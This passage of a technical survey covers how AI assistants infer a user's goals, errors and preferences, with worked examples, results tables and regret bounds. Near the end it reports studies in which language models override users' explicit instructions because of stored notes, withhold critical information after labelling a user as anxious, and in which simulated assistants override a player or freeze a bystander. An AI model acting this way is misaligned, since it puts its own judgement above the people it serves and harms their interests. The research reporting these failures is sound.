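to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$. The user gains a bonus on entering a state and pays it back on leaving, so the additions don't affect which policy is best. But they cancel only for that particular $\gamma$. If the designers assume 0.90 and the right value is 0.91, each step leaves a remainder of $-0.01\,\Phi(s')$. With $\Phi = 1{,}000$ for standing by the sink, the inferred rewards include a penalty of 10 points for every step that ends there. Since behaviour puts no limit on $\Phi$, it puts no limit on the penalty either.

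Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that exactly one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. They also object to measuring errors by the distance between parameters, because two reward functions can be close by that measure and still rank all policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues had deliberately treated identifiability as a separate question.

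The number of reward functions the assistant considers explains much of the disagreement. If only the landing pad's location is unknown, the inferred reward can't include enormous bonuses that cancel out. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the rewards may avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward function is still included. Choosing between a few drinks is closer to what Hong and colleagues tested, while the 2024 result is more of a concern for an assistant that learns an unrestricted reward function from months of behaviour. Even a short list of rewards doesn't protect against errors elsewhere in the user model, though. The two-way assistant considered only tea and coffee, and still reached 0.79 for the wrong one.

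Later work has mostly tried to model people's errors instead of assuming they are small. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) studies language models playing repeated games, and estimates their preferences together with their discounting, tendency to repeat actions, and lapses. Joint estimation doesn't remove the ambiguity, but it includes uncertainty about errors in the estimate of preferences, which is then less likely to be wrong with high confidence. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still learning the task. It proves guarantees for some ways of inferring their preferences, and proves that no guarantees are possible for others.

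*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) and Hong and colleagues both cite a finding by Chan and colleagues (2021) that the rewards of a person who errs in a known way can be easier to infer than those of a person who never errs. Someone who never errs always picks the better tea, whether it is slightly better or much better. Someone who errs less when more is at stake picks it more often when it is much better, so their choices also show how much they care.

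### What can settle the question

Tasks with known goals rule out the mirror-image explanation. If someone is asked to fetch tea, wants to do so and fetches it, they aren't pursuing their aims backwards. Reddy and colleagues used such tasks to estimate people's mistaken beliefs, and *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) uses tasks with known rewards to learn how people turn rewards into behaviour. This approach requires someone to set up the tasks, and participants must adopt the goals and behave the same way afterwards. A patient who exercises diligently in front of a researcher may not do so at home. Hong and colleagues also mention that Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's biases from a set of similar tasks, which proved difficult without prior knowledge of the biases.

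Changing the environment can separate people like Ana and Ben. If the app makes each session half as burdensome without slowing progress, Ana starts to exercise when she is four sessions from the goal and Ben when he is five, so at five sessions away Ben exercises and Ana doesn't. Rawat and Rust explain that behaviour in one environment can't identify rewards, beliefs and discounting together, but that behaviour in two suitably different environments can identify the rewards up to a constant if beliefs and discounting are known. Nofshin (2025), in *Human Models for Planning Behavioral Interventions with Reinforcement Learning*, calls choosing the environment a difficult search problem, and therapy apps get only tens or hundreds of interactions with each person. More environments also can't rule out the mirror image, which gets everything backwards in all of them.

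*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers an assistant that sees which options a user picks but not how they turn out. Suppose black tea is good 80% of the time and green tea 60%, and the user notices only half of the good cups. This user chooses exactly as an attentive user would if the teas were good 40% and 30% of the time. The paper proves that the assistant cannot distinguish the two users from their choices, however many it sees. An assistant that knew the real quality of the tea could compare the choices with it.

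Confirmation bias, the habit of discounting evidence against what one already believes, is easier to detect. The assistant can spoil several cups in a row of a tea the user trusts. An unbiased user will stop ordering the tea, while a user with a strong enough bias will keep ordering it. However, spoiling the tea conflicts with the assistant's job of helping the user. The test also can't identify the user who overlooks good cups, because that user notices bad ones as well as anyone.

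Asking the user directly is usually easier than running an experiment. After the search in the kitchen, the assistant could ask the user to read the new label aloud. Suppose a user with an outdated belief would read it correctly 95% of the time, and one who had trouble with the label 30% of the time. A correct reading makes an outdated belief 5.7 times as likely as trouble with the label, up from 1.8. But an answer is also behaviour, and interpreting it requires a model of how people answer questions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed what people said about their own values.

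Data from other people can fill gaps in one user's record if the designers assume that people have something in common. Reddy and colleagues had to pool data across participants to find out that the participants were ignoring unmapped objects. The therapy model uses the same chain of steps for every patient, which leaves only a few numbers to estimate for each one. This works less well for people who don't fit the shared structure, such as a patient whose good and bad weeks don't follow the chain. Pooling also can't rule out the mirror image, because a whole population that gets everything backwards looks the same in the data as a sensible one.

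Designers have to make some assumptions themselves. They can assume that people get what they want more often than chance would allow, or that rewards depend on a few features of the outcome. Skalse and Abate show how to state an assumption about rewards explicitly. If the true reward function has a 95% chance of being on the designers' list, and the method is reliable for everything on the list, then its result has at least a 95% chance of being reliable. The 95% is a judgement about people, and observing their behaviour may never correct it.

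Such a mistake can last a long time. The two-way assistant assumes that everyone knows where the tea is, so if the user forgets overnight and repeats the same search every morning, the assistant will still put the probability of coffee at 0.3 after a year.

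## Estimating a user model before use or during use

Designers can decide in advance what an assistant assumes about its user, as they did for the two-way assistant, or let it learn things such as how often this user forgets where the tea is. Offline estimation fits a user model before use, from existing data that usually covers many people. Online estimation fits or updates the model during use, from this user's own behaviour. Many systems do both, so designers have to choose which parts of the user model to settle in advance.

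### Tracking the user with fixed parameters

A system can learn something about its user during use without estimating the user model's parameters online. When the left cupboard opened, the assistant with four explanations raised the probability of coffee from 0.30 to 0.47. The table of chances used in that calculation stayed the same, and tomorrow morning the assistant will start again from 0.30. Gori and colleagues call such a system reactive, not adaptive. An adaptive assistant would also revise the table. If this user turned out to open the wrong door on half of the mornings when they know where the tea is, the assistant would raise the chance of a slip from 0.1 towards 0.5.

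The boundary between estimating a user model before use and during use depends on what the designers count as part of the user's state. A forgetting rate is usually a parameter, but the particle filter that Zhu and colleagues used in the T-maze infers it alongside the contents of memory. As a practical test, the assistant is estimating the model during use if anything it learned today changes how it interprets the user tomorrow.

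Updating an estimate of the user during a task is an old idea. Gori and colleagues mention Horvitz's work on mixed-initiative systems, in which the software can step in whenever it estimates that this would help. These systems could revise their estimates of the user's goals and preferences step by step, but they weighed only the immediate benefits and drawbacks of each action.

### One user's error rate

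The person who steers a cursor with two keys makes a good test case, because the user model is a single number. Suppose earlier users pressed the wrong key 10% of the time on average, and the designers describe the spread between users with a Beta(2, 18) distribution. A Beta$(a, b)$ distribution over an unknown error rate works like a record of $a$ errors and $b$ correct presses. After $n$ real presses with $k$ errors, the estimated rate is

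$$\hat e = \frac{a + k}{a + b + n}.$$

The new user has a tremor and presses the wrong key 30% of the time. The table compares the population prior with a flat prior, Beta(1, 1), which uses no data from other people and treats every error rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

| Presses so far | Estimate from population prior | Estimate from flat prior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 2, no errors | 0.09 | 0.25 |
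| 10, with 3 errors | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 100, with 30 errors | 0.27 | 0.30 |

The population prior carries as much weight as 20 presses, so on average a fraction $20/(20+n)$ of the initial gap remains after $n$ presses. The gap halves after 20 presses and takes 180 to shrink to 0.02. Meanwhile, the assistant gives too much weight to the user's presses. With an estimate of 0.17, it multiplies the odds that the target is on the right by five after a press to the right, while the correct factor for this user is 2.3.

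The flat prior works better for this user but worse for most others. It starts with an estimated error rate of 0.50, at which the assistant learns nothing about the target from a press, and after two faultless presses the estimate is still 0.25. Under the Beta(2, 18) distribution, only about one user in a hundred has an error rate of 0.30 or more. If new users come from the same population as the old ones, the estimate based on the population prior has the lowest possible average squared error.

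Besides an average and a spread, offline data can reveal distinct groups of users. For example, 95% of earlier users might have an error rate of 0.10, while the other 5% have a tremor and an error rate of 0.30. An assistant that starts with these two groups puts the probability that a new user has a tremor at 20% after 3 errors in 10 presses, and at 84% after 9 errors in 30. It then estimates the user's error rate at 0.27, which an assistant with the Beta(2, 18) prior would reach only after about 100 presses at the same error rate. However, the two-group assistant cannot represent a user whose error rate is 0.50.

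All these figures assume the assistant can tell which presses were errors, which requires knowing the target. It could run a short calibration task with known targets, or wait until the user confirms a selection and then look back at the presses that led to it.

### What each kind of estimate costs

Offline estimation needs data about other people, which *AssistanceZero* collected by recording people building houses. *Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Newman, Paxton and colleagues, 2024) used simulated users instead, but warns that artificial populations may not match real ones closely. It also raises the question of what happens to people whose preferences the data leave out. Zero-shot assistance doesn't need such data because it infers the user's aims and biases while it helps.

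Online estimation requires more work from the user. A robot could learn to load a dishwasher from a complete demonstration, but by then the user has already loaded it. Learning from corrections avoids this problem, though the user still has to notice and correct each mistake. The user may also have to wait, because retraining a large network in the middle of a task can leave the robot idle. Newman and colleagues treat idle time as an important factor in how people judge a robot partner.

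An assistant that starts with no model of its user makes its worst guesses first. These early errors matter little when it is adapting a menu, but they do matter when it is helping to steer a powered wheelchair. Population data make the early guesses safer for typical users, but a user with a tremor, whom the data represent poorly, gets the most overconfident help in the first minutes.

People also change. Take a user who makes 10 errors in 100 presses, then gets tired and makes 6 in the next 20. Starting from the population prior, the assistant estimates an error rate of 0.13 if it counts all 120 presses equally, and 0.20 if it counts only the last 20. The second estimate is closer to the user's current rate of 0.30, but a short record is noisy. A rested user with a true rate of 0.10 has about a 13% chance of making at least 4 errors in 20 presses, which would raise the estimate to 0.15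 or more. No record length avoids both lag and noise, so designers have to know roughly how fast the quantity they are estimating changes.

The assistant's help can also distort the data. Suppose larger targets reduce the error rate of the user with the tremor from 30% to 10%. The assistant may infer from the lower rate that the user no longer needs large targets and shrink them, which would bring the errors back. It could keep separate estimates for large and small targets. But while the targets stay large, it gets no new data on how the user would manage with small ones, and collecting that data means making the task harder for a while. Offline data can contain the same distortion if they come from people using an earlier assistant.

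### What changes within minutes and what hardly changes

The four kinds of user model each contain parts that change at different speeds. The table gives typical cases.

| Part of the user model | Changes within minutes | Changes over months | Hardly changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal state | Beliefs about where things are, fatigue | Skill, vocabulary | The fact that unused memories fade |
| Observations | Glare, background noise, where the user is looking | Eyesight, hearing | The limits of human senses |
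| Policy | Haste, willingness to accept one more suggestion | Habits, trust in the assistant | The tendency to take more care when more is at stake |
| Rewards | The current goal | Tastes | The wish to avoid pain |

Offline data suit the right-hand column best, because many people share these regularities and one person's record adds little. For the left-hand column, the assistant needs information from the current session, but it can often interpret this information with rules that designers fitted in advance. For example, people who believe the tea is on the left tend to open the left door. That rule can stay fixed while the assistant's estimate of the user's belief changes. A fixed model goes wrong most persistently on the middle column. A user who learns a keyboard layout over the summer will keep getting a beginner's help in the autumn unless the assistant updates its estimate of their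 skill.

The columns are only typical. An eye injury can change someone's sight in a second, and some people keep the same tastes for decades.

A user's preferences may also seem to change when they actually depend on the situation. *Cupid* (2025) tests whether language models can infer such context-dependent preferences, using 756 histories of chat sessions. For example, someone might drink strong coffee before work and decaffeinated coffee on Sundays. An assistant that treats every difference as drift would choose the wrong coffee each Sunday and again each Monday. If the reward function includes the day as an input, it can represent both habits without its parameters changing over time. But the assistant needs several weeks of data to tell a weekly pattern from a change of taste.

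### Starting from other people and correcting for one

A menu that moves popular items to the top saves time on each selection but confuses people who have learned the old order. If the move saves 0.3 seconds per selection and adds 6 seconds of searching in total, the user needs 20 selections to make up the lost time. The adaptive menus of Todi and colleagues (2021) are an early example of weighing this trade-off with models of how people search a menu. The system predicts the effects of possible changes, plans several changes ahead and leaves the menu alone when no change looks worthwhile. Its general model of menu search comes from earlier research, and it records what each person selects during use.

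The robot system that Newman and colleagues call BLR-HAC divides the work between a large model and a small one. A simulated person picks up an object, the robot puts it somewhere, and the person moves it if the place is wrong. The designers first train a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on simulated people with 1,000 different preferences. The transformer looks at the recent history and outputs a grid of weights, one for each pair of object and location. These weights then form a small model that the robot can update as it works:

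1. The robot puts the object in the location with the highest weight for that object.
2. If the person moves it, the weight for the robot's choice goes down by a fixed amount, and the weight for the person's choice goes up by the same amount.
3. If the person leaves it, nothing changes.

With 25 objects and 25 locations, there are 625 weights. Updating them takes about 1,250 arithmetic operations, compared with about 400 million for updating the whole transformer.

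Before any updates, the robot's placements were correct 77% of the time with 5 objects, 67% with 10 and 41% with 25. A simple linear model fitted to the same data reached 67%, 52% and 29%. Over 20 rounds with one simulated person, the small model performed about as well as a transformer that kept retraining.

In another test, the person's preference switched without warning after ten rounds. Every method got worse, but BLR-HAC's performance dropped the least. With 25 objects, the retrained transformer recovered faster than BLR-HAC, and Newman and colleagues think it made better use of the additional data. BLR-HAC's update rule is consistent with that explanation, since a correction about one mug changes only that mug's weights. All the users were simulated, and they corrected every mistake immediately.

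*Bootstrapping Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Reddy and colleagues, 2023) combined the two kinds of estimation for people who control a device with their eyes. A webcam turned each participant's gaze into a noisy signal of 128 numbers, which an interface had to translate into movements through a simulated space. The system learned from recordings of people using a basic directional interface, without a list of possible goals. Each recorded attempt ended with a label of success or failure.

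After this offline training, the system continues to learn as the user tries the new interface and reports whether each attempt succeeded. Half of each batch of training data comes from the old recordings, which keeps the network from forgetting what it learned from them. The 12 participants reached their goals more often with the new interface than with the basic one.

Learning during use lets the user and interface discover ways of giving commands that nobody used in the recordings. A user might find that a quick glance to the left works better than a long stare, and the interface can then learn to interpret the glance. But because the user and interface change at the same time, a translation that worked an hour ago may no longer fit. The method also needs a basic interface that already works some of the time, which may be hard to provide for people with the noisiest signals.

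### Training the inference in advance

An assistant can also be trained offline to handle uncertainty about the user. *Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference* (Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that shares nine small tasks with a simulated human in a maze. The agent keeps a probability that the human is heading for each task and updates it with Bayes' rule as the human moves. A neural network then takes 22 numbers as input and chooses the agent's action. These numbers represent the positions of the agent and the human, which tasks are finished, and the nine probabilities.

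The network is trained on many different combinations of these numbers, so it can learn, for example, to start on a task that the human is unlikely to choose, or to wait until the human's direction is clearer. During use, the probabilities change at every step but the network stays fixed, which makes the agent reactive in Gori and colleagues' sense.

The table shows average scores for this agent and for one that treats its best guess about the human's intention as certain. Completing a task earns 100 points, and each step subtracts 2.

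| Agent | Told the true intention | Infers the intention | Has no information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with uncertainty | 776.1 | 775.2 | 773.4 |
| Acts on its best guess | 768.7 | 763.1 | 754.5 |

Lin and colleagues credit the better scores to planning with uncertainty. Part of the advantage must come from something else, because the agent that trained with uncertainty was still 7 points ahead when both agents knew the true intention. Inferring the intention gained that agent only 1.8 points, about the value of one step. In a maze with nine tasks to share, it may not matter much which one the human is heading for. The inference makes a bigger difference for the agent that acts on its best guess, which loses 14 points without any information.

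The human in this test chose the best move 92.5% of the time and otherwise moved at random, and the agent's Bayesian update used the same model of human behaviour. When the human became more erratic, every agent's score fell, but this agent still outscored the others.

Bayes' rule is easy to apply to nine tasks in a maze. In a real home the possible goals are too numerous to list, and calculating how well each one explains the user's actions takes too long. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train a language model to do this inference in a single pass. The model reads what a person has done so far and proposes several hypotheses $m_i$ about the person's mental state, such as "setting the table for two", with a probability $q_i$ for each. Training rewards it with

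$$R = \sum_i q_i\left[\log P(a_{1:t} \mid m_i, s_{1:t}) + \log P(m_i)\right] - \sum_i q_i \log q_i.$$

The first term in the brackets measures how well the hypothesis explains the actions $a_{1:t}$ in the states $s_{1:t}$, and the second measures how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand. In the household tests, another language model estimates both. The final sum raises the score when the model spreads probability over several hypotheses. If two explain the actions equally well, splitting the probability evenly between them scores $\log 2$, or about 0.69, more than putting it all on one.

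For a given set of hypotheses, the reward is highest when each $q_i$ is proportional to $P(a_{1:t} \mid m_i, s_{1:t})\,P(m_i)$, as in Bayes' rule. The model thus learns to approximate Bayesian inference without labels for what the people in the training data were thinking.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in simulated apartments that were not in the model's training data. A helper watched someone do a household task and fetched things it expected the person to need. The table shows how much faster the task went with the helper than without it.

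| Model that infers the goal | Simulated user | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, a small open model | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-4B trained with *MindZero* | 19.1% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.7% | 23.4% |

Only twelve people took part, and the standard errors for the two better models are above 6 percentage points, so the study can't show which of them is better. The improvement over the untrained small model is much clearer. Google has since released newer models, but *MindZero* mainly shows that a model small enough to run locally can do this task well.

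Keeping several hypotheses contributed a lot to the result. A version that proposed only one goal achieved a speed-up of 10.3%, and a version without the reward for spreading probability achieved 5.2%. In a separate block-moving game, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash produced no speed-up because their guesses changed so often that the helper kept turning round and never picked anything up. Zhang and colleagues ran these models without extended reasoning to save time.

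All 12 participants had the same trained model, and its parameters stayed fixed during use. It could track what each person was doing, but it could not learn a person's habits over several weeks, such as always setting out an extra plate.

### How fast an assistant can learn

These experiments don't show how quickly a user and an assistant could learn to work together in general. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi et al., 2026) proves limits on this speed for a simple repeated game. In each of $T$ rounds, the user has a preference $\theta_t$ that the assistant can't see. The user acts, the assistant responds, and both receive the same reward. In the kitchen, each morning might be a round in which the user wants tea, coffee or cocoa and opens a door, and the assistant then gives them a drink.

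The measure of success is assistance regret, which compares the rewards they received with those of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight:

$$\alpha \max_{\pi_U,\, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\pi_U, \pi_A) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\pi_{U,t}, \pi_{A,t}).$$

Here $r_t(\pi_U, \pi_A)$ is the reward in round $t$ if the user follows $\pi_U$ and the assistant follows $\pi_A$. The factor $\alpha$ lowers the target to a fraction of the best possible total. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues set it to $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%.

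They prove that efficient algorithms for the user and the assistant can keep this regret to order $T^{3/4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per round then shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the user and the assistant agree in advance on a code that lets the user announce a new convention through a sequence of actions, the regret falls to order $T^{1/2}$, and halving the average shortfall takes only 4 times as many rounds. No algorithm can improve on that rate by more than logarithmic factors.

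No efficient algorithm can reliably approach a target above 63% either, unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which nobody has shown. This limit comes from the maximum coverage problem. Suppose a user can make three different gestures and an assistant can prepare any of 50 breakfast trays, each of which suits the user in some moods. The assistant sees only the gesture, so it can use at most three trays. Choosing the three that together suit the most moods is an example of this problem. For large versions, even guaranteeing more than 63% of the best result is NP-hard.

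The proof also suggests that the user should change conventions rarely and the assistant should adjust quickly when the user does. To do this, the assistant can run a standard learning algorithm separately for each user action, and it needs to know only its own options and the rewards.

These guarantees allow preferences to change from round to round, but not in response to what the user and the assistant have done. With three drinks and only two doors to signal them, the best convention in hindsight succeeds on at least two thirds of mornings. An opponent who knows the history and chooses each morning's preference to cause the most trouble can limit any learning algorithms to success on half of mornings. The regret is then at least $T/6$, so it keeps growing with $T$. This is a worst case, since real preferences aren't chosen to cause trouble, but the guarantees no longer hold once the assistant's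 help starts to shape what the user wants.

The set-up makes the assistant's task easier in other ways. The assistant sees the reward after every round, whereas a real one often has to guess whether the user liked the drink. The user also has to follow the prescribed learning algorithm, which means calculating a good joint convention from all past preferences. People won't do that in everyday use, so the results are better read as limits on what is possible than as predictions.

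### When a stored preference goes out of date

Chatbots with a memory feature do crude online estimation by writing notes such as "takes milk in coffee" and reading them in later conversations. Such a note is an estimate without a transition function, since it has no rule for when the preference might change. If the user later mentions being diagnosed with lactose intolerance, the chatbot has to infer that the note is out of date.

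Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (2026), a news article written by an AI, describes a study that tested whether nine language models could infer from events that a user's preference had changed. The study used 27,720 items. When users said outright that a preference had changed, the models almost always followed the new one. When an event merely implied the change, they were right 2.2% to 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.3% for people. The models did worse than chance, so they were systematically favouring the stored preference.

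The article reports that the models had not lost track of the event in a long conversation, and that giving them more time to reason did not solve the problem. Models that correctly wrote down what the event meant for the user were no more likely to act on it than models that did not. Presenting the exchange as an ordinary conversation instead of a test raised accuracy by 52 percentage points, but the models then began to override users' explicit preferences.

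These figures are second-hand, and the site carries a warning that its AI author can be wrong. Results about particular language models also go out of date quickly. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models and found that 44% had largely disappeared and another 34% had become much weaker. The large effect of the framing gives developers another reason to test their own system in the form people will use.

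An assistant can also be too quick to assume that a preference has changed. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes staleness, which means acting on a preference the user no longer has, from epistemic overreach, which includes treating the user as having changed position when they haven't. A chatbot that keeps suggesting milk after the diagnosis is acting on a stale preference, while one that stops suggesting milk for good because the user ordered a single black coffee is overreaching. An assistant that discards what it has learned about the user at every opportunity would get full marks on a test that includes only real changes.

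Some notes are wrong from the start because they record a passing state as a lasting trait. In one experiment in *Remembered as Brief* (2026), a user mentioned during an unrelated chat that they get anxious and are hopeless with numbers and forms. Five models recorded this in their notes in 78% to 100% of conversations. Such a note made three of the models leave out critical information 7 to 12 percentage points more often in later answers, although the user had never asked for simpler answers. If each note had a date and a mark showing whether the user asked for it or the model inferred it, the model would have some reason to rely on it less in later conversations.

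People don't always correct an assistant that puts its notes above their instructions. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) found that six language models held on to positions based on earlier conversations after the user changed direction, though this affected the work of only some of them. In an experiment with 360 participants, the assistant substituted its own judgement for some participants' instructions and gave them a letter asking for a suspension. Three quarters of them sent it, including 11 who said they ultimately wanted a cancellation. When the assistant objected openly instead, fewer people completed the task, but the letters they sent matched what they wanted.

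## Reasons to model less about the user

A chatbot that keeps suggesting milk to someone with lactose intolerance would be more useful if it had never noted how they take their coffee. The case for a detailed user model rests on three premises:

1. Good help depends on facts about the user that the assistant cannot see.
2. Modelling those facts helps more than errors in the model harm.
3. The gain outweighs the loss of privacy and the risk of manipulation.

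Each premise can be false even if the others are true. An automatic door helps people without estimating where they are going, and an accurate model of someone's weaknesses is also useful to anyone who wants to exploit them.

### Help without a guess at the goal

Suppose boxes block two of the kitchen's four cupboards. Moving the boxes would help the user, whatever they want to drink. Empowerment turns this idea into a number. It measures the influence a person keeps over future outcomes:

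$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a_{1:T})} I(a_{1:T};\, s_T \mid s), \qquad I(a_{1:T};\, s_T \mid s) = H(s_T \mid s) - H(s_T \mid a_{1:T}, s).$$

Here $a_{1:T}$ is a sequence of $T$ actions by the person, $s_T$ is the state that follows, and $H$ is entropy. The mutual information $I$ is the number of bits by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about $s_T$. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose their actions.

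If each sequence of actions always leads to the same outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the person can bring about. A user who can open one of two cupboards has 1 bit, and moving the boxes raises this to 2 bits. In an example from *AvE*, a robot controls four doors, but one is too small for the person and two lead to the same place. Opening all four gives the person no more empowerment than opening the right two.

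*AvE* tested the idea on 20 people who played Lunar Lander with a copilot program that could change their commands. Exact empowerment takes too long to compute during a game, so the researchers simulated ten random continuations from each state and used the spread of the lander's final positions as a substitute. People landed successfully in 33% of attempts when the copilot's training included a small bonus for this spread, and in 17% without the bonus. The copilot had mostly learned to steady the craft, which helps wherever the landing site is. Both copilots also earned a reward for landing in the right place, so the study supports adding empowerment to a task reward but provides little evidence about using it alone.

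The copilot without the bonus used model-free shared control, a method from Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It needs no list of goals and no formula for how people act:

1. A neural network takes in the state of the craft and the user's raw command, and estimates the value of every possible action.
2. The system discards the actions whose value falls below a threshold.
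3. It carries out whichever remaining action is closest to the user's command.

If a hard push to the left would crash the craft, for example, the system might push gently to the left instead. The method improved performance for 12 people playing the game, and Reddy and colleagues also tried it with four people flying a real quadrotor. The network does learn something about what users want, because users report whether each attempt succeeded and the network learns which commands go with success. That takes many attempts, and *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020) warns that giving feedback after every one may be tiring or impractical.

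### Empowerment for a programmer

The formula above considers the most influence a person could have. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* measures the influence they have when they act as they normally do, which is easier to estimate from data:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_U, \pi_A) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, I(a_{U,t};\, s^{+} \mid s_t)\right],$$

where $s^{+}$ is a state at some random later time. For a noisily rational user and a long enough horizon, the square root of this effective empowerment is at most a constant times the user's average reward. Raising empowerment therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for that average. The proof averages over users whose rewards are spread evenly across all possible states, as if people were as likely to want tea on the floor as tea in a cup.

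Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to code completion. Programmers often accept a long suggestion and then have to repair the part that rested on a wrong assumption. The training method looks for the point where the programmer has a real decision to make. It takes a finished program, cuts it at a random place $n$, and asks a language model $\hat\pi$ how predictable the following text is. The assistant learns to suggest the longest continuation that is still predictable enough:

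$$i^{*} = \max\left\{\, i : -\log_2 \hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta \,\right\}.$$

Here $\ell_{1:n}$ is the text so far and $i$ is the length of the suggestion. With $\eta = 4$, the setting in the user study, the whole suggestion must have a probability above 1/16. If the next four words have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.05, the first three together have a probability of 0.65 but all four have 0.03, so the assistant learns to suggest only the first three. Predictable text carries little information about how the program will develop, so programmers give up little influence by letting the assistant type it.

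Eighteen people tried both this assistant and an untrained version of the same model whose suggestions were capped in length. Of these, 78% said they preferred the trained one. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the untrained version, and people accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2%. They also deleted less of what they had accepted. In simulation, the method beat models trained to stop after a fixed or random number of tokens, so brevity alone probably doesn't explain the preference. All the problems came from programming competitions, where the task is clearer than in most software work.

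### What empowerment still assumes

These methods don't estimate what the user wants, but they still model the user in other ways. Ellis and colleagues' method needs a prediction of what the programmer will type next, which is a policy model. In a gridworld test, *AvE* assumed that the person could move into any free neighbouring space. An assistant that assumed something similar about a kitchen would count a high shelf as available to a user who can't reach it.

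The user's knowledge is harder to capture. A user who can open either of two cupboards has 1 bit of empowerment under the original formula, whether or not they know that the tea has moved. An assistant that maximised this number would clear away the boxes but have no reason to tell the user where the tea is.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that the original formula has no clear link to reaching goals and ignores the limits of human reasoning. They propose to measure a person's power as

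$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g(s)^{2},$$

where $C_g(s)$ is the probability that the person would reach goal $g$ from state $s$, discounted for delay. The sum covers a wide range of goals the person might have. Squaring favours reliable options, so four drinks that the user manages to get half the time count as much as one drink they can be sure of. Telling the user where the tea is now increases their power, because they become more likely to find it. But the assistant can calculate this only with a model of how the user acts given each goal, including what they know. Heitzig and Potham derive the measure from axioms and leave experiments to a companion paper.

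A more basic objection is that people often want to give up options. Suppose a user can travel to any of eight cities and asks the assistant to book a non-refundable ticket to one. Booking reduces their choice of destination from 3 bits to 0, so an assistant that valued only empowerment would keep putting it off. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a couple who decide to have a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. The same problem appeared in the lander game, where a copilot with too large an empowerment bonus overrode the player and hovered. An assistant can respect a settled choice only if it can learn about it, though an explicit request may be enough.

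Empowering one person can also disempower another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant in small grids with movable boxes. They counted the layouts in which the bystander had less influence than with a randomly acting assistant. When the assistant could only push neighbouring boxes, this happened in 43% of layouts if it maximised the user's empowerment and 49% if it inferred the user's goal, but the difference could be due to chance. When the assistant could move any box and also freeze the bystander for three steps, the figures were 27% and 96%. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove that noise. Counting the bystander's empowerment as well helped in about half the affected layouts, but lowered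 the user's reward.

Good help therefore doesn't always depend on hidden facts about the user. An assistant can clear an obstacle or type predictable code without estimating this particular user's goals, but it must estimate them to book the right ticket.

### When errors cost more than the model gains

The gridworld in *AvE* allows a direct comparison between inferring a person's goal and ignoring it. Blocks surround a simulated person on all four sides, and the assistant can move the blocks but cannot see the goal. The table shows the results of 100 trials for each assistant.

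| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from all spaces on the grid | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The failures happened when the assistant put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no new information, and neither of them moved on.

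Whether the short list of goals is worth using depends on how bad a failure is. If a failure counts as 20 steps, inferring the goal is faster on average when the right goal is missing from the list less than 27% of the time. If a failure counts as 1,000 steps, the most each trial allowed, that limit drops to about 0.5%. A wrong suggestion in a menu is closer to the first case, and a wheelchair steering into a wall is closer to the second.

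Inferring the user's reward can also be worse than not inferring it. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* tested assistants in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated cook trained by imitation. The table shows average rewards in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | *AvE*'s measure | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
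| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the Cramped Room, one of three kitchens tested without real people, the assistant that inferred a reward did much worse than one that moved at random. But the method from *AvE*, which leaves out the user's goals, did worst in all three kitchens, so leaving them out does not by itself make an assistant safe.

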